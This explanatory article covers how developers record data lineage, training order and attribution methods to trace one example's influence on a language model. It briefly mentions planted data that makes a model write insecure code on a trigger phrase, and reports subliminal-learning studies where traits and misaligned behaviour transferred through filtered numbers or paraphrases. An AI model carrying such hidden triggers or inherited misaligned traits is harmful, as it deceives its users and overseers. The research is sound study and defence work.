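# What training records are needed to trace a training example's influence on an AI model

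## What it means to trace a training example, and what a training run leaves behind

Tracing a training example means finding out how one piece of data, such as a web page, a photograph or a chat log, affected an AI model that learned from it. A developer trains a model by feeding it enormous quantities of such data and gradually adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The file of parameters left at the end doesn't show which examples affected them, so anyone tracing an example has to rely on records from the run, new experiments, or estimates that researchers call data attribution.

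Three kinds of people ask something like "what did this data do to the model?" Someone learns that a company trained on their old forum posts and wants them removed. An investigator notices that a model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and suspects that somebody planted the data behind it. A novelist says the company copied her book. That question covers at least four separate questions, and the answers differ more often than one would expect.

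A training example can be in the collected data without being used in the training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an unusually open family of language models for which this was possible. The developers gathered a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and drew from it a mix of 5.93 trillion for the first stage of training. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, went through the whole mix, but they stopped the larger one, with 32 billion, at 5.5 trillion tokens. A search of the pool would therefore find a page even if it had reached neither model, and a page in the mix still had roughly a 7% chance of missing the larger model at that stage.

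Anyone with access to the model can test whether it reproduces an item by prompting it, without any records, and the novelist will probably start here. But a model that recites a famous paragraph may have been trained on four hundred copies of it, so removing one file from the corpus might change nothing. Resemblance can also mislead. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) notes that visual similarity between two images does not fully capture the influence of one on how the model handles the other.

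An item's influence is how the model would differif it had been trained without that item. This is the hardest question to answer, because it concerns a model that doesn't exist. It is also the one an investigator most needs to answer, because a planted file proves little if the model would have misbehaved anyway.

A training example can leave no detectable effect by the end of training. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. For each of eight random seeds, they trained four copies that were bit-for-bit identical through step 199. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one sequence of text in three of the copies. One copy received a 194-token passage about Jimmie Nicol, a real stand-in drummer for the Beatles, another received a matching passage about an invented pianist, and the third received random characters.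 Fifty steps later, the copy that had seen a passage predicted it better than the copy that had seen the other passage, by about 0.04 nats of cross-entropy (the standard measure of prediction error), and this held for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. For the invented passage, this is decent evidence that the effect faded, since the test could have detected a gap of 0.025 nats. For the true passage, the threshold was 0.079 nats, so the full original effect could have remained undetected. The experiment covered only one pair of passages, introduced early in the training of one small model, so it doesn't establish that the effects of single examples generally fade.

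### One training step, from document to update

Speck and Shepard's run is small enough to follow from start to finish. It begins with documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A tokenizer converts each document into a list of integers. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) uses the simplest arrangement on the same collection, adding an end-of-text token after each document, joining all the documents into one stream, and cutting the stream into windows of 1,024 tokens without regard to where documents begin or end. Each window is a training example, so a short post may share its example with three unrelated documents, and a long essay may be split across six windows.

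The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes best-fit packing, which arranges documents into 8,192-token sequences so that fewer are split. Documents in the same sequence can still affect each other. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3's developers packed documents together without blocking attention between them, so one document's text serves as context for predicting the next. A document is therefore not the same as a training example, and any request that starts from a document must first identify the training examples that contain its text.

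Each training step processes a batch of windows. Speck and Shepard used batches of 256 windows, or about 262,000 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues used batches of 4 million tokens for their smaller model and 8 million for the larger, or roughly 500 and 1,000 windows of 8,192 tokens. For each position in each window, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the token that actually came next. Software then works backward through the network to compute the gradient, g, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly.

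A window's own gradient would be the most direct record of the direction in which that window pushed the model, but standard training never computes a separate gradient for each window. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) explains that standard training stacks the whole batch and computes the combined gradient with one large matrix multiplication per layer.

The optimizer, usually AdamW, turns the gradient into a change. For each parameter θ it keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares:

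```
m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
θ ← θ − η·( m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λ·θ )
```

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages, λ pulls the parameter toward zero, and ε prevents division by zero. The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero. Together, m and v make up the optimizer state. In the usual setup, which *FORGE* (2026) describes, the optimizer reads the gradient and both averages from memory and writes back new averages and new parameters before the next batch arrives.

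A single window has a small but measurable effect. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, swapping one row in 256 changed the batch gradient by 2.2 to 2.5% of its size. The effect also persists in m and v, which changes later updates. Because v holds squared gradients and appears in the denominator of the update, adding an example's gradient back later doesn't undo its effect. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that methods that ignore this and treat AdamW as plain gradient descent lose a good deal of accuracy.

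### What survives the run

When the run ends, the developer has the final parameters, the training code and a configuration file. The developer usually also has a log of the loss at each step and a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A full checkpoint also includes the optimizer state. The corpus often survives, though perhaps without the cleaned and packed version used in training.

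A training run discards nearly everything else: the intermediate results inside the network, the gradients, and almost all the intermediate parameters and optimizer states. This is mostly because they take up too much space. Speck and Shepard's run went through about 2.4 million windows. Storing one full gradient for each, at two bytes per number, would take around 600 terabytes, while the model's parameters fit in a quarter of a gigabyte.

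The order of the data takes far less storage. For *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of language models, the developers did not store the shuffled order. Their code uses a rule to regenerate it from a seed, and can list the documents used for any step or checkpoint. This works as long as someone keeps the seed, the run's configuration and the exact version of the corpus.

Even careful experimenters discard records they later want. Speck and Shepard wrote 191 checkpoints in each run and kept five. They kept the full per-step loss log, which showed an odd dip after the swap. The gap in loss between an altered copy and its unaltered counterpart shrank until about step 210, then grew roughly a hundredfold by step 300. Their nearest checkpoints were at steps 199 and 249, so they couldn't tell whether the parameters had also moved closer together and then apart, and they recorded the dip as unresolved.

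### Three versions of influence

To ask what a model would be like without a training example, we also have to specify which model we mean. We call the output or behaviour under investigation the query, and measure the example's influence as the increase in the model's loss on the query when the example is left out. A positive number means the example helped.

Average leave-one-out compares two populations of models. Train many times on the full data with fresh random seeds, train many times without the example, and subtract one average loss from the other:

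```
influence = average loss without the example − average loss with it
```

Influence is averaged over seeds because each seed changes the starting parameters and the order of batches, which produces a different model. Plots in *f-INE* (2025) show the loss on a single test item varying markedly between runs on identical data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a draw from a distribution of possible models and this kind of influence as a shift in the mean. It also shows that the mean can miss important effects. In a small regression task, removing one data point moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between the retrained models. Averaging also requires many training runs. An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 runs to measure the influence of 50 examples over 50 seeds, on a training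 set of just 1,024 sequences.

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out measures an example's influence within a single training run. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) formalised it, building on earlier work by Hara and colleagues. The method returns to the step where the run used the example, repeats that update without it, and then continues through the same later batches to the end. The influence is the final loss of this altered run minus the final loss of the real one. It depends on when the example was used. An early page about quantum computing loses much of its influence if many similar pages follow, and two identical copies used at different steps can have different influence.

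*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) defines single-model attribution and gives a method for computing it by working back through the training run. The goal is to determine what a particular model would have done if an example had been removed from its training data. The starting parameters, the order of the examples and every other source of chance stay fixed, and only the data changes. Each example has a weight, normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the example from every batch in which it appears.

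A toy model shows how much the versions can differ. It has one parameter, which starts at 0 and at each step moves halfway toward the number it receives. If it is trained on 4, 0, 2 in that order, the parameter goes to 2, then 1, then 1.5. Without the 4 it ends at 1, so the 4 raised the final value by 0.5. If the 4 comes last, after 0 and 2, the parameter ends at 2.5 instead of 1, a difference of 1.5. Over the six possible orders, the effect of the 4 ranges from 0.5 to 1.75. The average leave-one-out effect is 1.0, which matches the actual effect in only one of the six orders.

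With a single pass through the data, the trajectory-specific and single-model figures are the same. They differ if the model trains on the sequence 4, 0, 2 twice. Single-model attribution removes both showings of the 4, which lowers the final value by 0.4375. Trajectory-specific attribution removes one showing at a time, and the final value falls by 0.0625 without the early showing or by 0.3125 without the late one.

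The versions need different records. Average leave-one-out requires the corpus, the training recipe and a great deal of computing. It doesn't need this run's seed or data order, because the procedure draws new ones. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out requires the step at which the run used the example, the parameters and optimizer state at that moment, and every later batch and learning rate. Single-model attribution requires the same for every appearance of the example, plus everything else needed to reproduce the run, including the software and hardware. If a training log exists, batch composition and learning-rate schedule are easy to match by replaying it, as Deng and colleagues note. Replaying the log can't remove the error from rounding and the slight unpredictability of GPU arithmetic, but this error was comparatively small in their experiments.

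Ilyas and Engstrom make the difference precise by splitting a method's expected squared error in two. One part is the distance between the method's prediction and the average outcome over seeds. The other is the scatter of individual runs around that average, which no method that predicts from the data alone can remove. If the randomness is fixed, the scatter is zero. Repeating a perfect single-model method over many seeds also gives the average, but even perfect knowledge of the average doesn't reveal what happened in one run. The person with the forum posts, the investigator and the novelist are all complaining about one particular model that already exists, so average influence fits their complaint worst, although it requires the fewest records.

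When training examples are cut from a continuous stream of text, "without the document" is ambiguous. Deleting a 700-token document makes every later window start 700 tokens further along in the original stream, so every later training example changes too. Blanking out the document in place avoids this but is a different counterfactual, so an answer should specify which one it assumes. Another complication arises when a model generates some of its own later training data, as in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats this case, in which removing an early example would have changed the data the model produced from then on. Replaying the old log without that example holds the later data fixed, and so leaves out part of the effect.

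### Scoring an attribution method

Because measuring influence takes so much retraining, researchers mostly estimate it, for instance with an influence function, a formula based on gradients and the curvature of the loss. They commonly check the estimates with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. Most attribution methods give each example a score and estimate a group's effect by adding its members' scores. To test these sums, researchers retrain the model on random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, and average it over many queries. A score of 1 means the method ranked every subset correctly, while guessing scores 0 on average.

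Suppose a method gives training examples A to F the scores 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0 and −0.05. Each score is the predicted rise in loss on one query if that example is removed. An experimenter removes five pairs of examples, one pair at a time, and retrains after each removal.

| Removed pair | Predicted rise | Rank | Measured rise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 5 | 0.09 | 5 |
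| A and D | 0.35 | 4 | 0.03 | 3 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 3 | 0.06 | 4 |
| C and D | 0.15 | 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| E and F | −0.05 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 4. With m subsets and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)). With five subsets, this gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

It is hard to tell from five subsets whether a score of 0.8 is good, because random guessing scores at least that well one time in fifteen. Small samples also lower the score. A formula in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) implies that a method with a true score of 0.8 would average only about 0.7 on five subsets, if predictions and outcomes follow the bell-curve pattern that fitted the paper's data well.

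Retraining noise lowers the score further. The current definition compares predictions with the average result over seeds, which a few retrainings estimate only roughly. For a small image classifier, Vary and colleagues found that changing the seed caused about 3.4 times as much variance in the output as changing the subset. By their formula, a perfect predictor of the average would show an ordinary correlation of about 0.47 with one retraining per subset, and about 0.77 with five. The noise was much smaller in their two language-model tests. To get dependable reference values for the classifier, they trained 12,000 models, using 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets. Compute demands on this scale limit LDS evaluations to small models.

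A method can have a high LDS and still make large errors. In the table, the method predicted a rise of 0.50 where retraining gave 0.09. Multiplying every prediction by a hundred would leave the score at 0.8, because rank correlation does not measure whether predicted changes have the correct magnitude, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. The removed groups are also large. Vary and colleagues left out half of the training data each time, and a method can rank the effects of such removals well but still misjudge the effect of a single document. For this reason, the 2,550 runs in *LoRIF* removed examples one at a time, as a check alongside the LDS.

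## Recording where each item came from and how it was changed

These methods can score a document only if someone can find it. People start with a web address, a file or a remembered passage, but the model was trained on windows of tokens that several programs had already cleaned, merged and cut up. Data lineage connects the two by recording where an item came from and every step that changed, copied, merged or dropped it before training.

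Suppose someone wrote a 300-word forum post in 2019 about repairing a bicycle's gear hub. A scraper (a site that republishes other people's pages) later copied it and added a footer, and another forum member quoted it in full in a long reply. The developers of Olmo 3 documented how they prepared their web data, and their steps show roughly what would happen to such a post.

### Collecting, extracting and filtering

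Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies large parts of the web and publishes the copies. The snapshot files hold each server's response together with the page's address and the time of the visit. The address and time should stay attached to the text from then on, because a developer needs the address to tell a site owner which of their pages it took, and the time to determine which version of an edited page the model learned from.

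Records of permission also need dates. Many sites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit, and the owner can change it at any time. Ettinger and colleagues ran their own crawler for academic PDFs, which followed robots.txt, didn't bypass paywalls and collected 238 million files. To support a claim of compliance in a later dispute, a developer needs copies of the robots.txt file and any licence notice from the day of the crawl.

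Next, a program strips out menus and markup. Ettinger and colleagues used Resiliparse for web pages, but reused text from an earlier project, DCLM, when that project had already processed the same snapshots. For PDFs, they used versions 0.1.49 to 0.1.53 of olmOCR, which transcribes pages with an AI model.

The version matters because developers identify texts by content hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the text. Changing a single comma changes the hash. If a new version of the extractor handles line breaks differently, a lookup for the gear-hub post will fail even though the post is there. A developer therefore needs a hash of the raw page, a hash of the extracted text, and the name and version of the extractor.

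Filters then cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. They removed pages that were on blocklisted sites, too short or too long, full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases, or not in English. Unless the developer logs which rule removed each page, it can't tell a page it threw away from one it never collected, or find out what a faulty rule removed. A log with 40 bytes for each of the 252.6 billion documents, enough for a hash and a code for the rule, would take up about 10 terabytes, compared with 36.5 terabytes of text in the finished web pool.

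### Exact and near copies

Most of the remaining pages were duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues hashed the text of every document and kept one document per hash, which reduced the total from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion.

Some efficient deduplication methods don't record which documents matched. *K2-V2* (2025) describes another open model whose developers used a Bloom filter, a block of bits in which each new document switches on a few positions. If a document's positions are all on already, the program treats it as a duplicate and drops it, but the bits don't identify the earlier document. Writing every document's hashes to a file before dropping any duplicates would be enough to recover the groups of matching documents later.

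The scraper's copy of the forum post has its own footer, so its hash differs and it survives exact matching. To catch such copies, developers compare overlapping runs of words, often five words long. The Jaccard similarity of documents A and B is the share of their distinct runs that both contain:

```
J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

The 300-word post has 296 five-word runs, if none repeats. A copy with a 40-word footer added has 336, including all 296 from the original, so their Jaccard similarity J is 296/336, or about 0.88.

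Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take far too long, so a method called MinHash reduces each one to a short signature. A hash function gives every run a pseudo-random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to belong to any run in the union, so the two documents have the same minimum with probability J. Repeating this with many hash functions gives a list of minima for each document. The program splits the list into b bands of r values and treats two documents as possible duplicates if they agree on every value in at least one band. The probability of that is:

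```
1 − (1 − J^r)^b
```

With 14 bands of 8 values, the program has a 99.8% chance of detecting the scraper's copy. But if the forum reply quotes the whole post and adds another 300 words, J is only 0.50, so the chance of a match is about 5%.

Ettinger and colleagues ran MinHash and then checked the similarities within each cluster directly, which removed another 23% of documents. To catch cases like the reply, they also searched for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more and cut the repeats, keeping at least one occurrence. They did this separately in 57 shards, or portions, of the data. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the results depend on which copies end up in the same shard. If documents are assigned to shards at random, the post and the reply will end up in the same one less than 2% of the time.

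Ettinger and colleagues kept the document with the latest crawl date from each near-duplicate cluster. K2-V2's developers preferred curated sources to Common Crawl, and newer documents to older ones. Both rules are reasonable, but either can keep a scraper's copy of a post instead of the original. If Common Crawl visited the scraper's page last, the corpus holds the text under the scraper's address. When the author asks about their own page, a developer who searches by its address will find nothing and will tell them in good faith that the page isn't in the corpus, even though its text is.

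Even if the author finds the scraper's copy and has it deleted, deduplication will keep the next most recent copy, perhaps the original, when the developer reruns the pipeline for the next model. The forum reply may also remain. A record of the cluster, listing every member's address and hash and which one was kept, would let the developer remove all the matched copies at once.

Leftover near-copies matter because models learn from them jointly. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted artificial sequences in a model's training data and measured how well a test could distinguish them from sequences the model had never seen. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies of a sequence gave a score of 0.90. Replacing four tokens in the copies lowered it only to 0.87, and replacing roughly a third of the tokens still gave 0.68, compared with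 0.59 for a single copy. These results suggest that removing one copy and leaving nine slightly altered ones would do little to remove the sequence's influence.

Larger models may make this worse. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that the gradients of documents with the same meaning become more alike as models become more capable, so paraphrases increasingly act like exact duplicates. Hashing can't detect paraphrases, and checking for word overlap often misses them too.

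### Text that models rewrite or select

Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite web text. Suppose a model turns the gear-hub post into a numbered guide. The guide's facts come from the post, but it has a different hash and may share few five-word runs with the post. Unless a log links the guide to the post's hash, a request to delete the post won't lead to the guide's removal. The log must also record the generating model's exact version, the full prompt and the sampling settings, because the guide may pass on something from that model too.

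Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design. A hidden instruction tells a "teacher" model to love a certain animal. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything else. The experimenters fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and ask for its favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that when the teacher's animal was the owl, Cloud and colleagues' students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student through number lists, even after the experimenters removed numbers with negative associations.

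Gisler and colleagues tested a setup closer to a rewriting pipeline. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. An AI judge rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed telltale words. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of these paraphrases, another copy of the model named dolphins 19 points more often than a copy fine-tuned on neutral paraphrases. The effect was 11 points for eagles and under 4 points for three other animals, and for owls it wasn't statistically significant. When the dolphin-loving model paraphrased sentences insulting dolphins, the models fine-tuned on its paraphrases still favoured dolphins by 18 points.

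It isn't clear how much of this happens in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, and fine-tuned them mainly with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small add-on matrices. The effect grew and then shrank as they made the matrices larger, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 13% with no system prompt.

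Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. This fits the open models they tested but may not explain the results on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. They found no transfer through numbers in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers passed to Llama-3.1-8B through paraphrases. All these experiments involve fine-tuning, so the results may not hold for pretraining on a mixture of many sources.

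Even so, these findings are a good reason to keep generation logs. An investigator could read every paraphrase in Gisler and colleagues' data and find nothing about loving dolphins. They suggest tracking provenance and testing the generating model directly, which requires a record of which model it was. The log should also include sampling settings, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the data affected the outcome much more than the seed for training.

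The log should also record models that only select data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a variant in which a method picks existing examples that agree with a prompted teacher, instead of having the teacher write examples.

In practice these links are hard to follow. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents an AI agent that searches papers, model cards and code for the models and datasets behind a release. For four unusually well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies that a second AI system could confirm from the cited sources. Some chains were eight links long, and the developers hadn't known about some of the links. The true number of dependencies is probably higher, because the agent could find only what someone had written down.

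Developers need to record what their filters were trained on, as well as what the filters removed, because a filter can connect a dataset to another model. For example, the developers of FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, selected the pages with a classifier trained on quality ratings from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama 3's licence forbids using the model's output to improve other language models, and whether that covers ratings used to train a filter is an open question. SmolLM3's developers trained on FineMath, but their model card doesn't mention Llama. FineMath pages also make up 2.56% of Olmo 3's main mix, although Olmo 3's developers deliberately excluded reasoning samples that involved Llama models elsewhere in their data.

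### Mixing and tokenizing

After cleaning, Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages by topic and quality into 480 groups and chose how much of each to use. At most a third of the web documents entered the final mix. They repeated other sources. GitHub code contributed 137 billion tokens to the pool but 409 billion to the mix, so each token of code appears three times on average. The record should give each document's number of copies, its quality score, and the version of the classifier that assigned the score. Without the number of copies, someone deleting a file may leave two copies behind, and an investigator can't tell how often a suspicious page could have appeared in training.

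Tokenization is the last change to record. *SwaFlow* counted 6.35 trillion tokens in a mix that Ettinger and colleagues put at 5.93 trillion, mainly because it used a different tokenizer. A token position therefore can't be interpreted without the tokenizer's name and version. *SwaFlow* made each token file from a single input file and published an index of where every document begins and which row it came from. Investigators can use these records to trace any stretch of tokens to a source document, and an order log to find the training step that used it.

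### Searching the finished corpus

A searchable index lets people take text a model wrote and look for the same words in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built such an index for *OLMoTrace*. It covers all 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2 32B's training data.

The index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that runs from that position to the end. Passages that begin with the same words are therefore next to each other in the list. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the model's response, the program looks up where the response from that word onward would fall in the sorted order. The longest match must be one of the two neighbours, so each starting word needs only one lookup, and the program can run all the lookups at the same time.

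OLMoTrace then discards matches that lie inside longer ones and ranks the rest by the product of their tokens' frequencies in the corpus, lowest first, which favours long passages with unusual words. It keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of the response, retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, and sorts the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the conversation. In a test on 98 conversations with responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on average. It ran on one machine with 64 virtual processors, no GPU and 40 terabytes of solid-state disk. Users can also see the address of the original page for most pretraining documents, because the developers kept it.

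A match proves only that the words are in the corpus, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as proof that the document affected the response. In one of their examples, the model solved a competition problem and wrote out the calculation for choosing 4 items from 10, which gives 210. The same line appears in its training data, but a model that had learned to do such calculations from other examples could also have written it. If a passage occurs in more than ten documents, OLMoTrace shows ten at random, and the search doesn't identify which documents affected the response.

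A source can also influence a response without sharing its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, but beyond 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Each renamed variable breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many files share.

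### What audits found and what developers publish

Much of the source and licence information that developers could copy into a lineage record is missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources and licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets with the help of legal and AI experts, which suggests that reconstructing this information afterwards takes a lot of work.

More recent audits cover Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 7.1% of models there declare their training datasets. For popular models that do, the study traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, and 62.3% of the chains included at least one item with no declared licence. Permissive licences were kept from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but every category of licence with stronger conditions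 was kept in fewer than 7%. A model's label is therefore a poor guide to its data. A dropped licence isn't necessarily a violation, though, because it is legally disputed whether a dataset's licence binds the models trained on it.

A dataset's licence label can be wrong from the start. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence although the rights holders hadn't given permission. Copying that label into a lineage record would have preserved the mistake. Saving the licence text and the page where the developer found it would be safer, but often there is no text to save. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.5% of the permissively labelled datasets checked didn't include the licence text.

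Most developers who release a model's parameters publish little about its data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 releases against 24 requirements. The 14 open-source releases met an average of 16.07 requirements, while the 27 that mainly shared parameters met 5.19. Some of this gap comes from the grouping itself, which depended partly on access to data and code. But documentation also got worse more often than it improved within model families, with the score falling in 11 of 24 pairs of successive releases and rising in 6. For example, the first Llama report named its data sources and gave the share from each, but later Llama reports don't.

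Even the most open releases have gaps. The training mixes that Ettinger and colleagues published are reconstructions. They list every document that contributed at least one token, so the model may have trained on only part of a listed document. The published web data also has repeated passages marked for removal, but no instructions for cutting them. SwaFlow's developers therefore left the passages in, which affected 14.3% of documents, so their models trained on slightly different text from Olmo 3's.

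Developers who can't release their data could still publish hashes and processing logs. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes this for hospital records. For web data, published hashes would let the forum member hash their gear-hub post and look it up. They would have to reproduce the extracted text exactly, so the developer would also need to publish the name and version of its extraction tool.

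## Recording which examples the model saw at which step

A lineage record can trace the gear-hub post to a position in a file of tokens, but it doesn't show how many times or at which steps the model trained on that text. For that, a developer needs an order log, which either lists the examples used at each step or contains a rule for regenerating the list.

The step matters because an example's effect depends on when the model saw it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, into which they had planted book passages, biographies and test questions, some of them up to 256 times. When they planted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model hadn't memorised them. When they planted them only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than a model that saw the same texts throughout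 training. A list of documents without steps would be identical for all three models, so it couldn't explain these differences.

Such a list can also hide repeats across stages of training. Liu and colleagues' index for OLMoTrace includes 81 million documents from mid-training (a shorter stage on selected data), but leaves out mid-training sources that had already appeared in pretraining. This makes sense for a text search, but a user who finds a document can't tell whether the model was trained on it again during mid-training.

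### From document to step

An order log has to connect each document to the sequences that contain its tokens, and each sequence to the step that used it. Megatron, a widely used training library, does this with three tables, according to NVIDIA's *datasets package* documentation. The document index lists the documents in the order the program joins them, with one entry per document for each pass through the data. The sample index gives the document and offset where each sequence begins. The shuffle index gives the order in which training uses the sequences.

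Take four documents, A to D, with 700, 1,100, 400 and 800 tokens. The document index puts them in the order C, A, D, B, and the program cuts the result into three sequences of 1,000 tokens. The shuffle index then puts the third sequence first. With one sequence per step, training runs like this:

| Step | Sequence | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Third | Last 1,000 tokens of B |
| 1 | First | All of C, first 600 tokens of A |
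| 2 | Second | Last 100 tokens of A, all of D, first 100 tokens of B |

The model is trained on the end of B before its beginning. In a real run, the two parts could be 100,000 steps apart, so a request about one document may involve several steps that are far apart.

People need to search the log both by document and by step. Someone asking about the gear-hub post needs every step that used it, and an engineer who sees the loss jump needs the documents used at that step. *TokenSmith* (Khan, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that retrieves the sequences for any step of a Megatron-style run. Khan and colleagues point out that OLMo 2's developers inspected the batches behind their loss spikes and found sequences full of repeated phrases.

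The log also needs to record how the program packs documents into sequences. OLMo-core's *data loading* guide describes best-fit packing, in which the program can either split a document that is longer than a sequence across several sequences or truncate it and discard the rest. If the program truncates the document, a log that names only the document would not show that the model trained on just part of it.

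Changing the seed can change the examples themselves. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained the same language models with up to ten seeds, using software that shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. Each seed therefore placed documents next to different neighbours and cut them at different points, so a sequence number from one run does not identify the same text in another.

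### Storing the order or regenerating it

The simplest order log stores the identifier of every sequence in every batch. A run of 2 trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 uses about 977 million sequences, so at eight bytes per identifier, the log takes up roughly 8 gigabytes, far less than the tokens themselves. Van der Wal and colleagues released the tokenized, already shuffled data for each seed, which is larger but easier to use. Each run has about 300 billion tokens, or 600 gigabytes at two bytes per token.

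The other design regenerates the order from a seed, as *SwaFlow* does. It uses a keyed permutation, a function that takes a slot number and a key and returns the sequence for that slot. No two slots receive the same sequence, and the program can compute the sequence for any slot without computing the earlier ones.

A Feistel network is a common way to build such a function. Number sixteen slots from 0 to 15 and write each as a pair (L, R) with values from 0 to 3, so that slot 6 is (1, 2). One round of scrambling is:

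```
(L, R) → (R, L + f(R) mod 4)
```

The key determines f. If f(2) = 3, then (1, 2) becomes (2, 0), which is number 8. To reverse the round, the program reads R = 2 from the first half, computes f(2) again and subtracts it from the second half. Several rounds with different functions give a well-mixed order. Because every round is reversible, a program can also find a sequence's slot, and neither direction requires a stored table.

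With batch size B, step t uses slots tB to (t + 1)B − 1. SwaFlow's batches hold 4,096 sequences, so slot 1,000,000 belongs to step 244. All the models in the suite share the same order and batch size, so they train on the same text at any given step.

Besides their document index, SwaFlow's developers published the seed, the permutation's parameters, the mixture weights and a list of input files with checksums. With these records, their tool can trace a step to its source files without rebuilding the tokenized data. To test it, they traced 170 sequences from eight points in training and tokenized the source documents again. Every sequence exactly matched the data used in training. If those 170 were a random sample, the true failure rate is probably below 2%. But a test at only eight points could easily miss an error confined to a short part of the run, such as the steps after a restart.

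### When the seed gives the wrong answer

A seed describes the order the developer planned. Several ordinary events can make the actual order different.

Removing one document from the corpus shifts every later sequence and can change the number of sequences to shuffle, which in a Megatron-style run can rearrange the whole order. A developer who deletes a page on request may therefore be unable to look up when the model saw anyone else's pages. Blanking out the document in place would avoid this. Wei and colleagues faced a similar problem when they planted their texts, so they inserted each one into a finished sequence and trimmed that sequence back to its original length, leaving the others unchanged. Khan and colleagues' tool also edits tokenized files this way. They note that an earlier experiment, which retokenized the whole corpus, couldn't keep the unchanged documents in the same order.

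The batch size can change partway through a run. If SwaFlow's runs had switched from 4,096 to 8,192 sequences at step 100, slot 1,000,000 would belong to step 172 instead of 244. The number of machines can also affect the order of the data. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) fixed the tokenization, sequence length and seed so that several models would train in a controlled order, and also needed a data loader whose order doesn't depend on the number of devices.

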